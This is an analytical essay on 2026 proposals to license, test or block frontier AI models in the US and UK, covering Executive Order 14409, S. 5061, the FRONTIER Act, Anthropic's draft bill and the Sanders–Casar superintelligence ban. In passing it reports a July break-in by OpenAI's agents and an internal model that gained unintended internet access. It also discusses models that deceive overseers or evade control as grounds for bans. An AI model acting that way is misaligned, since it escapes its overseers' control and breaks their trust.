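President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It invites developers to give the government their most capable models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before a planned release, according to *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding. Companies can decline. The order includes no request to developers before training, and its testing provisions may not be read to authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

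Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, another Anthropic model. Export controls normally restrict what a company may send abroad or share with foreign nationals, but these ended all public access to the models, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. The article calls this a stark contradiction of the June order. The controls did reverse policy, but the order's clause about licensing limits only what the order itself authorises, and the department's power over exports comes from other laws.

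On 26 June, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but offered it only to a small group of partners, and told the government who they were. The company said the government had asked for a limited launch. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone that day. The administration agreed to a broad launch on 8 July.

By early August the administration had reportedly finished the testing framework the order called for, but did not publish it. Senator Mark Warner and four other Senate Democrats asked the administration to explain its standards for judging a model's national security risk. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Warner's office, described those standards as opaque.

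### The objection to approval without published criteria

The Center for American Progress called the result a "de facto licensing" system. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group that had welcomed the Romney bill, did the same. No statute required either company to get permission. But the order against Anthropic was binding, and when OpenAI received its request two weeks later, it already knew what the government could do to a company that displeased it. The Center for American Progress argues that this turned a voluntary programme into an implicit threat.

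The label fairly describes the effect on the leading companies, although it rests on two cases, only one of which involved a legal order. It is too generous in another way, because OpenAI had no published standard to meet, while an applicant for an ordinary licence can usually read the criteria, expect an answer by some date and appeal against a refusal.

Without published criteria, a developer cannot prepare for a review, a court has little to compare the decision with, and the public cannot tell a safety decision from a political favour. The Center for American Progress gives two hypothetical examples: an administration secretly gives one party's campaign committee early access to a new model, or it delays one company's model while clearing one from a rival in which the president's family has invested. But the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, and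 the administration was trying to have the company designated a supply chain risk. The Center accepts that the restriction on Mythos may have been legitimate. Outsiders have no good way to find out, much as GAO could not tell whether health officials were referring enough pathogen research for review.

Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) concluded in June that the government had shown it could stop a model but had not settled who should make such decisions, on what evidence, or how the public would know they were justified.

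Some secrecy is reasonable, since a developer that had seen the test questions could train a model to pass. But the government could still publish the dangers it tests for, the level of risk it will accept and how long it will take. The Center for American Progress and ARI would both keep the power to restrict a model. The Center would have Congress allow temporary restrictions, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. ARI wants a fair and clearly defined procedure for the most serious cases. It would also have the government do the testing at first, because there is no private market of independent assessors yet.

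### Which reviewers could refuse a model

The proposals that followed differ most in whether they would let anyone stop a model's release. Unlike the Sanders–Casar bill, none of them would require approval of a training run.

| Measure, 2026 | Reviewer | Power to stop a release | Required before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Federal testers | None under the order | Nothing |
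| Warner's S. 5061 | National Security Agency | None | Nothing |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | None | Nothing |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers | None for the verifiers; the Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order | Company registration |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Still in dispute | Yes, with a challenge in federal court | Nothing reported |
| Anthropic's draft | Private evaluators | A federal court could block a model if the Commerce Department asked | Nothing reported |
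| White House accord | Company teams and outside auditors | None announced | Nothing reported |

### Compulsory testing without a veto

Warner introduced the Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act (S. 5061) on 21 July. A developer would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic intelligence, access to a covered model at least 21 days before release. This access would include the model's parameters and the software needed to run it. The NSA would share guidance on security threats, which the developer could ignore. As King & Spalding point out, the bill does not make the developer delay release until testing is finished and provides no way to settle disagreements about the results.

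A developer that withheld access would face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed on the market without the NSA's guidance, a tenth of the minimum in S. 2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. The Attorney General would first have to give the company seven days to comply. Developers would also have to enter their models in a public register before release.

S. 5061 has no compute threshold. It covers any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy, or public health or safety (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). This definition would include a small model very good at hacking, and better algorithms would not make it obsolete. But like any capability threshold, it would be a poor trigger for training approval. "Could be modified" is also very broad, because users can retrain an open model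 for many purposes. Developers would depend on the bill's risk board, inside the standards agency NIST, to design tests that showed which models were covered.

The Senate record of the bill shows no action after its introduction. King & Spalding thought it unlikely to pass in its current form before this Congress ends.

OpenAI had proposed something similar on the day Trump signed his order. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) asks Congress to make CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, permanent and give it more money, expert staff and secure computers. Once CAISI had the capacity, developers would have to submit the most capable models to it for evaluation before public release. CAISI would recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a model. The developer would publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, even for lack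 of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Public findings would put some pressure on companies, because a developer that released a model against CAISI's advice would have trouble claiming later that it had not known about the danger. OpenAI also opposes blanket protection from liability. The rule on deadlines is a more serious weakness, because testing would be compulsory only while Congress funded CAISI well enough to finish on time. The companies with the most models to submit could overload it unintentionally.

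Part of the blueprint would apply before a company decided to release anything, though it requires nothing before training. Outside assessors certified by CAISI would periodically examine the most capable developers, including their internal use of models and progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its successors. Axios quoted a similar suggestion to assess the most capable models inside each company every quarter. A government would learn much more about the next training run from such reports than from seeing only finished products.

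Third Way, a centre-left think tank, has also backed mandatory vetting. Leading AI companies have instead proposed a self-regulatory body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). King & Spalding cite reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has discussed the idea with the industry. FINRA is a private organisation funded by brokerage firms. It writes rules for them, inspects them and can fine or expel them, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Most firms that sell securities to the public must belong, so expulsion can put a firm out of business.

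An AI body with equivalent powers could refuse a company membership, which would make membership close to a developer licence. But unless a law made membership compulsory, a company that disliked a ruling could leave. The plan would also have to meet ARI's condition that developers not be the only ones setting the standards. It is not yet clear whether the body would examine training runs.

### The FRONTIER Act

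Two days after Warner, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026). The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) turns one part of their earlier, broader draft, the Great American AI Act, into a bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its duties increase with the developer's size.

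Starting a year after enactment, a large developer would have to file a disclosure statement with the Commerce Department and pay a fee before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model. "Large" means more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. This is the only step that any proposal in the table clearly requires before training, and it is a light one. The company would name its offices, main owners and contact people. It would not have to describe a planned run, and the department would have no grounds under the bill for refusing an accurate statement. The fine for training without filing would be $10,000 a day. A run on 50,000 chips rented at $2 an hour each costs $2.4 million a day, so the fine would add about 0.4%.

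Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a private verification organisation licensed by the department. At least every six months, the verifier would report on whether the company's safeguards were adequate, both for released models and for internal use. The standard is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, a comparison that neither Salvador's Board nor the office in the Romney bill would have made. The company would have 14 days to explain how it would respond, and the verifier would have another seven to give an opinion on that plan.

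No clause requires the company to follow the recommendations or to wait for a favourable report before releasing a model. The verifier has a reason to be frank, because it would lose its licence if a model it had verified proved inadequately protected. It would keep its licence if it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the company failed to carry out. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

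The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. No other proposal in the table comes as close to a power over training. But the FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Read literally, this wording, which is also a problem in S. 2938, would let the Secretary stop a run that had already passed that figure but not one about to start. An order would normally extend to later models trained substantially on the restricted model's outputs or parameters, so it could also prevent a company from using them to build a successor.

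The trigger for an order, an "imminent catastrophic risk", is broader than its name suggests. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must help with a weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. The risk is imminent if it is "present or impending", so it must exist now or soon, but the harm could apparently be years away. The bill also sets no minimum probability, so the Secretary would have to decide whether, for example, a 1-in-10,000 chance of a million deaths (100 expected deaths) was material.

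The Secretary would first issue a provisional order, and could do so without warning if there was no time to hear the company beforehand. The company would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 more days to decide. The provisional order would last at most 45 days, but the Secretary could replace it with a final order lasting 90 days and renew the final order based on new findings. Until the Secretary issued a final order, courts could hear only constitutional claims. Someone who deliberately broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years, and the civil fine could reach $10 million a day.

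The bill partly answers the complaint about arbitrary decisions. Every order would have to state the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary would have to publish the reasons for any final order, with redactions. Congress would receive a copy of any order within three days. But a provisional order as short as OpenAI's 12-day limited launch would probably end before a court could review whether it was reasonable, and if it lapsed, the Secretary would not have to publish it. The bill also requires a technical assessment before a final order only if the department has published relevant test methods. This creates a bad incentive, because the department would have more freedom if it published none. A deadline for publishing the methods would remove that incentive.

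The bill would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could no longer use export controls for that purpose. It might still restrict a model for other reasons, such as to prevent a foreign government from gaining a commercial advantage.

The department could raise the compute threshold by regulation, but only Congress could lower it to account for better algorithms. The FRONTIER Act and S. 5061, like S. 2938, will lapse when this Congress ends unless they pass first.

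### The Senate negotiations

Senators John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, have been working on a bill that would give the government a regular power to block releases. Stan reported on 14 September that a company could challenge a block in federal court, but that the negotiators were still discussing how much power the government should have. They also disagreed about who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to test their models with government experts. Cruz described the talks as being about catastrophic biological and nuclear threats.

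The senators had not published a text. The reported terms cover the design and release of products and would not require notice or approval before training, although a general duty to design a model with care might influence how a company trained it. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by 29 September and that it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the November election. The senators do not appear to have introduced one since.

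### Anthropic's draft bill

In June, Anthropic called for governments to have the legal power to block models that pose a "significant risk of catastrophic harm". Its framework would have covered models trained with more than 10^25 operations by companies with large AI revenues or research budgets, and tied fines to a company's worldwide revenue, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Anthropic later circulated a much narrower draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October.

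Under the draft, the government could block a model's release or use only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to issue the order. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

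Headlines such as CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) and TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) drew attention to Anthropic's draft bill and its thresholds, which are similar to those in other American bills. The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures, and *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that all current American bills set the threshold at more than 50 to 100 deaths and more than $1 billion in damage. The more important difference between the draft and the other bills is in their procedures.

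Under Anthropic's bill, the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the evaluators who had examined the model (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could stop the model without first going to court, and a court could later overturn a final order only if it was unlawful or unreasonable. Anthropic's version would protect a company much better against a hostile administration, but it would be slower, and a judge with no technical staff would have to weigh the evidence afresh while the model might already be in use.

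Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that the judge would have to consider the harm a block would do to the developer, users and the public, but would not have to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The judge would be unlikely to overlook that harm, since the department would have to prove a grave danger in its petition. But the wording would allow a judge to find the danger proved and still refuse the order because of the harm a block would do. Calvin also thought the draft would probably make it harder than it is now to get a court order restricting a frontier model, because it would stop state courts and legislatures from suspending models on grounds of catastrophic risk.

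Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the department and certify themselves. A developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. This objection is strong because a company could choose a lenient evaluator without paying for a particular finding. The FRONTIER Act's licensing rules reduce this risk, though a company would still choose among the licensed organisations. Hashim also objects that only Congress could tighten the rules, because the draft would override state laws and the department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

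Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, failures to contain a model and the risks of automated AI research. These provisions might affect a company's work before release, but none of the reported terms would require it to notify anyone before a training run or get approval for one.

An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft as containing "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot. After several days of criticism, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints. He did not promise to drop the requirement to go to court, the provision that most limits the government's power to refuse a model.

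### The White House accord

While Congress was deadlocked, the administration turned to voluntary commitments. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on safety standards that include independent audits and protections against models gaining unintended access to computer systems (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) described four layers of oversight, including internal controls, outside audits and scrutiny by each company's board of directors.

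These commitments cover how a company manages its work in general. They resemble the conditions of a developer licence, but companies do not need a licence, so a regulator has none to revoke. An auditor might notice that a company was about to start a dangerous training run, but could only report it.

The Straits Times reported that Trump also planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety. Of the administration's proposals, this is the closest in form to a national review board. Without a statute, the board could only advise, unless officials used other powers to enforce its advice, as the June restrictions show they might. Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation.

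## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026, six days before President Trump and the heads of AI companies agreed on voluntary safety standards. The bill would stop the largest training runs. It would permanently ban superintelligence, immediately pause other advanced AI, and then require developers to hold a charter from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

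### The permanent bans

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a short summary by Sanders and Casar from early September, defines superintelligence in two ways. A system qualifies if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

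The summary sets a low bar for superintelligence, since a system only has to match people across a broad range of tasks. On the day the sponsors announced the bill, OpenAI released a model called Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, Axios reported. A model that deserved that label would arguably be superintelligence under the summary. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes a higher bar in the text introduced on 23 September, which requires the system to beat human performance in most domains or tasks. That definition would exclude a model that only equals people, but someone would still have to decide which tasks to count and which people to compare it with. S. 2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, has a narrower definition that also requires long-term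 autonomy and the potential for uncontrolled self-modification.

The Sanders–Casar bill would also ban some systems that fall short of superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them, even for use inside the company. The first is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and another is the ability to get around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions three more, which are deceiving humans, modifying its own functions, and giving significant help ("uplift") to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological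 weapons.

Stan calls self-modification a warning sign to watch for, which suggests monitoring, but the wording in Reason makes it grounds for prohibition.

This second ban covers much of what a compute threshold misses, including small models that are good at hacking and models that a company never releases. It could also outlaw some safety research. To learn how to detect deception, for example, a laboratory might train a small model to deceive its overseers. That model would have a listed trait, so developing it would be illegal unless the department could exempt approved experiments.

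### The pause

The pause would apply to advanced systems, which the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines as those trained with 10^25 operations or more, according to Stan. That is a tenth of the figure in S. 2938 and the FRONTIER Act, and the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The standard estimate gives

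6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

operations, almost four times the threshold. A run of exactly 10^25 operations would cost about $14 million at the chip prices assumed earlier for the Blumenthal–Hawley proposals, so the pause would affect many companies besides the leading laboratories.

Stan names no official who could change the threshold. A fixed threshold would do less harm in the Sanders–Casar bill than in S. 2938 or the FRONTIER Act, because the ban on precursor traits would still apply to dangerous models below it, but harmless models above it would have to wait.

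Stan reports that the pause would start immediately and end when the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Sanders and Casar say the department must also have a process for reviewing models. MeriTalk reported that Congress would have to establish the safety rules, but the sponsors' summary gives that job to the new agency.

The summary sets no deadline for any of this, unlike the emergency moratorium in the Center for AI Policy's model bill, which would need Congress's consent after a year. "Fully staffed" is also an odd test, because large agencies nearly always have vacancies. Political opponents can keep a new agency incomplete for a long time. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but the Senate did not confirm its first director until July 2013, largely because Republican senators wanted to weaken the bureau first. Senators who wanted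 the AI pause to continue could use the same tactic. An administration that disliked the pause could instead hire quickly and issue clear but lenient rules. A deadline would help with stalling but not with lenient rules.

The bill therefore stops work by default until the government acts, the opposite of the default in S. 5616, the 2024 bill by Senator Romney and his colleagues.

### Charters, plans and final approval

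After the pause, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter, a form of developer licence, according to Stan. Cappelletti (2026) wrote in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press story, that advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment. Roll Call reported that the department's rules would require companies to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. These accounts are compatible if the charter covers the company, the plan covers one project and the final approval covers the finished model.

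The legal effect of the plan is the least clear of the three. If the department had to accept a plan before work began, the bill would create training approval, the last of Belfield's three steps. If the company only had to file it, the requirement would be closer to his earlier steps, notice and risk assessment. "Final" approval suggests an earlier one, but Roll Call mentions no power to reject a plan. The department might settle this in its rules, which Sanders and Casar want to cover the safety of development as well as deployment. Even if filing were enough, a company would need its charter before it could lawfully start a run above the threshold.

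The precursor ban could leave these charters with little to cover. Reason points out that when the sponsors introduced the bill, they said today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. The ban lists both abilities. If the sponsors are right, the leading models would be illegal even if their developers held charters.

A company might make such a model lawful by removing the trait, and Sanders and Casar would have the agency supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. Removal would be difficult because developers mostly train models to refuse dangerous requests, which leaves the underlying ability in place, and the first trait is a "capacity". The ability to speed up AI research also consists largely of writing software and analysing experiments, which are among the main reasons people pay for these models. A department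 that applied the list strictly could charter only models much weaker than the current ones. If it applied the list more loosely, it would have to decide how much acceleration counts as "greatly", and that decision would matter more than the compute threshold.

### The department and its Advisory Board

The department would make the decisions, with advice from an Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board. Sanders and Casar describe the Board as a group of AI experts who would provide "independent scientific and technical advice". They do not specify its size, who would appoint its members, or whether members could work for AI companies. They also do not mention seats for biologists or weapons specialists, who could judge better than AI experts whether a model helps someone design a weapon. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity has a wider membership.

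The Board's independence would give companies limited protection, because the Board would only advise. The decision would belong to the head of a cabinet department, whom the Constitution lets the president dismiss at will. A dispute like the one between the Trump administration and Anthropic could therefore affect who gets a charter, unless the bill lets companies challenge a refusal in court under clear criteria. The Risky Research Review Act, by contrast, would give the decision to board members whom the president could remove only for cause.

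The agency would monitor frontier systems "at all stages of the lifecycle", which should include training and internal use. That is broader than S. 2938, which does not restrict internal use. But the sponsors' summary does not list the material a developer must hand over, as S. 2938 does, and it has no rule on entering data centres. Inspectors would need rules on both to find undeclared training runs. The agency would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, so it would have to be sure it had found every copy.

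### Penalties from nuclear law

Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar describe as similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution.

The comparison is only roughly right. A federal law against helping a terrorist power's nuclear programme does carry a 20-year maximum sentence, but anyone who knowingly makes or possesses an atomic weapon without authority faces at least 25 years. More importantly, both nuclear offences require knowledge or intent, whereas, according to Reason, the AI bill's criminal penalties also cover reckless violations. Recklessness generally means being aware of a serious risk and ignoring it. An engineer who suspected that a new model could greatly accelerate AI research but kept training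 it might meet that standard.

That rule has mixed effects on testing. A company could not safely ignore obvious signs of a banned trait, but it would have a reason not to look for subtle ones, because if it found the trait, it would knowingly possess an illegal model. Protecting companies that promptly reported a trait and stopped work would give them more reason to look.

The sponsors do not appear to have borrowed anything from biological review. Their summary does not mention it, and their announcement cites biological weapons only as a danger. Like the select agent programme, the bill would restrict possession regardless of who pays for the work. But the select agent rules name particular organisms and let registered laboratories study them, while the bill names abilities and would ban systems that have them instead of licensing people to handle them.

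### The supporters' argument

The sponsors argue mainly that companies are losing control of their models and cannot be trusted to stop development. The announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cites the July break-in by OpenAI's agents. It also quotes promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause development if their models became too dangerous for their safeguards. The sponsors said that none of the three had taken meaningful steps to keep those promises and that the bill would hold them to their word.

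*Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training in September after a network misconfiguration gave an internal model limited access to the internet. This shows that a company will sometimes stop, but OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and when to resume, and Casar objects to that. He told reporters that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry". As he implies, makers of aircraft and medicines need permission before they sell a new product, though few industries need it before they build one.

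The sponsors also argue in their announcement that AI has recently created new viruses, so it could help develop weapons that kill tens of millions of people. In one published case from 2025, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute used genetic models called Evo to design viruses that infect bacteria and are harmless to people. Training the largest Evo model at the time took about 2 × 10^24 operations, a fifth of the bill's threshold, so the pause would not have covered it. This argument therefore supports the ban on precursor traits more than the pause.

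Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, even though it could end their employers' main line of work. Cappelletti quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, as saying that superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Cappelletti also quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, who called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. Their support is evidence that some insiders think the danger is serious, but neither man defends the details of the charter or the list of traits in his statement.

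### Lost benefits and uncertain definitions

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, called the ban "a profound mistake" on the day Sanders and Casar announced it. ITIF (2026) argued that more capable AI could speed up medicine and science, raise productivity and lower costs for families. Casar addressed this kind of concern when the bill was introduced, saying that it would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. Some of the best-known scientific systems are small. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, took less than a thousandth of the computation that would trigger the pause. But scientists also use general models, for which his answer is weaker, and it does not address the precursor ban, which could take existing models away from them.

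Reason objects that the bill punishes systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. Most safety licensing does the same, and waiting for harm makes little sense if the harm might be irreversible. Reason's complaint about definitions is stronger. The bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" (AI that builds better AI) once and doesn't define it. The first precursor trait is similar, but it is unclear how much acceleration it allows. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. People could reasonably disagree about whether that counts as "greatly".

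Lorica, a technology writer who is sceptical of new regulation, asks whether a ban on recursive self-improvement would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or one that runs experiments and picks the best results. Engineers would need to know, since they could face 20 years in prison. He thinks it would be more practical to require companies to evaluate an internal model before using it to develop its successor, although someone would still have to set the criteria, and he doubts that a company's own assessment would be enough. Under this approach, the first precursor trait would trigger a review instead of a ban, as most dangerous experiments do under the biological rules.

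The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call.

### Foreign competition

A binding approval rule applies only to companies within a government's jurisdiction, so foreign rivals can keep training while those companies wait. If the rivals catch up, the United States may lose commercial and military advantages and its influence over how others build AI. Trump has described AI as a race that the United States leads "by a lot" and has rejected what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" it. Casar said that some people, including some in the tech industry, had objected to a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement.

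The objection is stronger the longer the pause lasts. Suppose American companies were nine months ahead when the pause began. By Mark's figures, the procedural steps alone for new federal rules take 210 to 360 days. Even if the department opened on the first day, a rival that kept up its pace would close most or all of the gap before anyone received a charter. The rival might slow down, however, because American companies would no longer be releasing new models for it to learn from, and it would still need enough advanced chips. An approval system with short deadlines and no initial pause would give a rival much less time to catch up.

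The bill would combine the domestic ban with diplomacy, making it American policy to seek agreements against superintelligence anywhere in the world, coordinate with allies, and use tools such as export controls. The new department would work with the State Department on the agreements. In an interview excerpted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar compared such agreements with those of the Cold War. Sanders urged Trump to discuss limits, including a ban, with President Xi Jinping, who was visiting Washington the week the bill came out.

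The Cold War provides some support for acting first. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union, and in 1972 both countries signed a treaty banning them. But the treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing. Representative Ro Khanna's request to Trump and Xi was more modest than a ban, but it included "basic inspections". Without some way to check foreign data centres, an American government could not tell whether other countries were matching its restraint or exploiting it.

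Trump said that "Whoever wins superintelligence wins", which assumes that the winner could control it. Sanders doubts that anyone could. If he is right, building it first has no value, but a ban in one country would only delay the danger unless others joined. The competition objection is therefore stronger against the temporary pause on today's advanced systems, which their developers can mostly control and sell, than against the permanent ban.

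### After the midterms

From the start, the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, as Cappelletti reported. It is now S. 5493 in the Senate and will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

Casar has already turned to a smaller bill. Days after the midterm elections of 3 November, he posted "Ban RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement. In an interview released on 11 November, he called a "skinny bill" on the subject an important priority for the new Congress and thought it might attract Republicans, according to Reason. A bill that short might leave out the department and its charters. He described a halt "until we have better control on the situation", which sounds like a conditional pause. When asked how the ban would work, he pointed to S. 5493, so the new bill could have the same unclear definition of its central term.

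Any such bill would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. Democratic gains in the midterms could bring more hearings and votes, but not a two-thirds majority. Lorica expected such proposals to struggle in Congress but thought some might become litmus tests in the 2028 Democratic presidential primary.

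## Proposals for an AI licensing authority in the United Kingdom

The Sanders–Casar bill would bind most of the leading AI companies, because they are American. The United Kingdom has much less power over them. It has a highly skilled government testing body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), but the only leading laboratory headquartered there, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company. Of the main British proposals since 2023, only an early suggestion from the Labour Party and a scheme from the campaign group ControlAI would clearly require developers to get a licence.

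### Labour's retreat from licences

In June 2023, Lucy Powell, the opposition Labour Party's culture spokesperson, argued that developers should need a government licence to work on advanced AI. She suggested that an arm's-length body, funded by ministers but not run by them from day to day, could manage the licences, as happens with medicines and nuclear power, according to The Spectator Australia's *Labour's AI attack strategy comes unstuck* (2023). Fox News quoted her as worrying about the lack of rules on how companies build, manage and control large language models, so her concern began well before release.

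In Powell's two examples, Britain's medicines regulator approves each product before it goes on sale, while its nuclear regulator licenses an operator to use a particular site and attaches 36 standard conditions. Some of those conditions let the regulator name stages of work that cannot begin without its consent. An AI licence modelled on the nuclear one could therefore also require consent before each large training run.

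Britain's regulations on genetically modified organisms are a closer precedent than either. A laboratory must notify the Health and Safety Executive before it starts low-risk (class 2) work, and must get the Executive's consent before it starts moderate-risk or high-risk work (classes 3 and 4). The regulations apply to both companies and universities, whoever pays for the research. They combine notice and approval much as Belfield proposed for training runs, but the hazard of the experiment determines which one applies.

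By November 2023 Labour was promising more limited regulation. According to LBC's *Labour vows to force firms developing powerful AI to meet requirements* (2023), it would require companies to report before training models above a capability threshold and to carry out safety tests with independent oversight. The reporting requirement is a form of notification, though its capability threshold would be hard to apply before training.

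Labour's 2024 manifesto, quoted by Computer Weekly, promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Either a licence or a duty to publish test results would keep that promise, but the party's plans were closer to the second. Shortly before becoming science secretary, Peter Kyle said that Labour would put the institute on "a statutory footing" and make companies release their safety data. Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, predicted a formal version of the companies' voluntary commitments.

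Labour won the election in July. In the King's Speech that month, the new government announced no AI bill and said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" (Toby Bond, in *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*). Thirteen months earlier, Labour had supported a licence.

### Lord Holmes's AI Authority

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, introduced the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill on 22 November 2023. It would create an AI Authority to make sure that existing regulators took account of AI and treated it consistently. The Authority would also look for gaps between their responsibilities, coordinate a review of existing law, monitor risks across the economy and support supervised trials of new products. The functions listed in the bill's first clause do not include granting, refusing or revoking permission for anything.

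The bill would impose some duties on companies through later regulations. Any business that develops, deploys or uses AI would have to appoint an AI officer and let auditors accredited by the Authority examine its systems. Anyone training AI would have to give the Authority a record of the third-party data and intellectual property they used, and assure it that they had consent. This is the bill's most specific rule on training, and it protects copyright holders more than public safety. The bill sets no compute threshold, so a small shop that used a chatbot would need an AI officer, as would OpenAI.

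A minister could change the Authority's functions by regulation, and might try to use that power to add licensing. But British courts tend to read such powers narrowly, so a licensing system would be much safer from legal challenge if it had its own Act of Parliament. The Holmes bill therefore proposes coordination rather than licensing.

The bill passed the Lords in May 2024 and lapsed when the general election ended that Parliament. Holmes reintroduced it in March 2025, but it has not become law.

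### ControlAI's three licences

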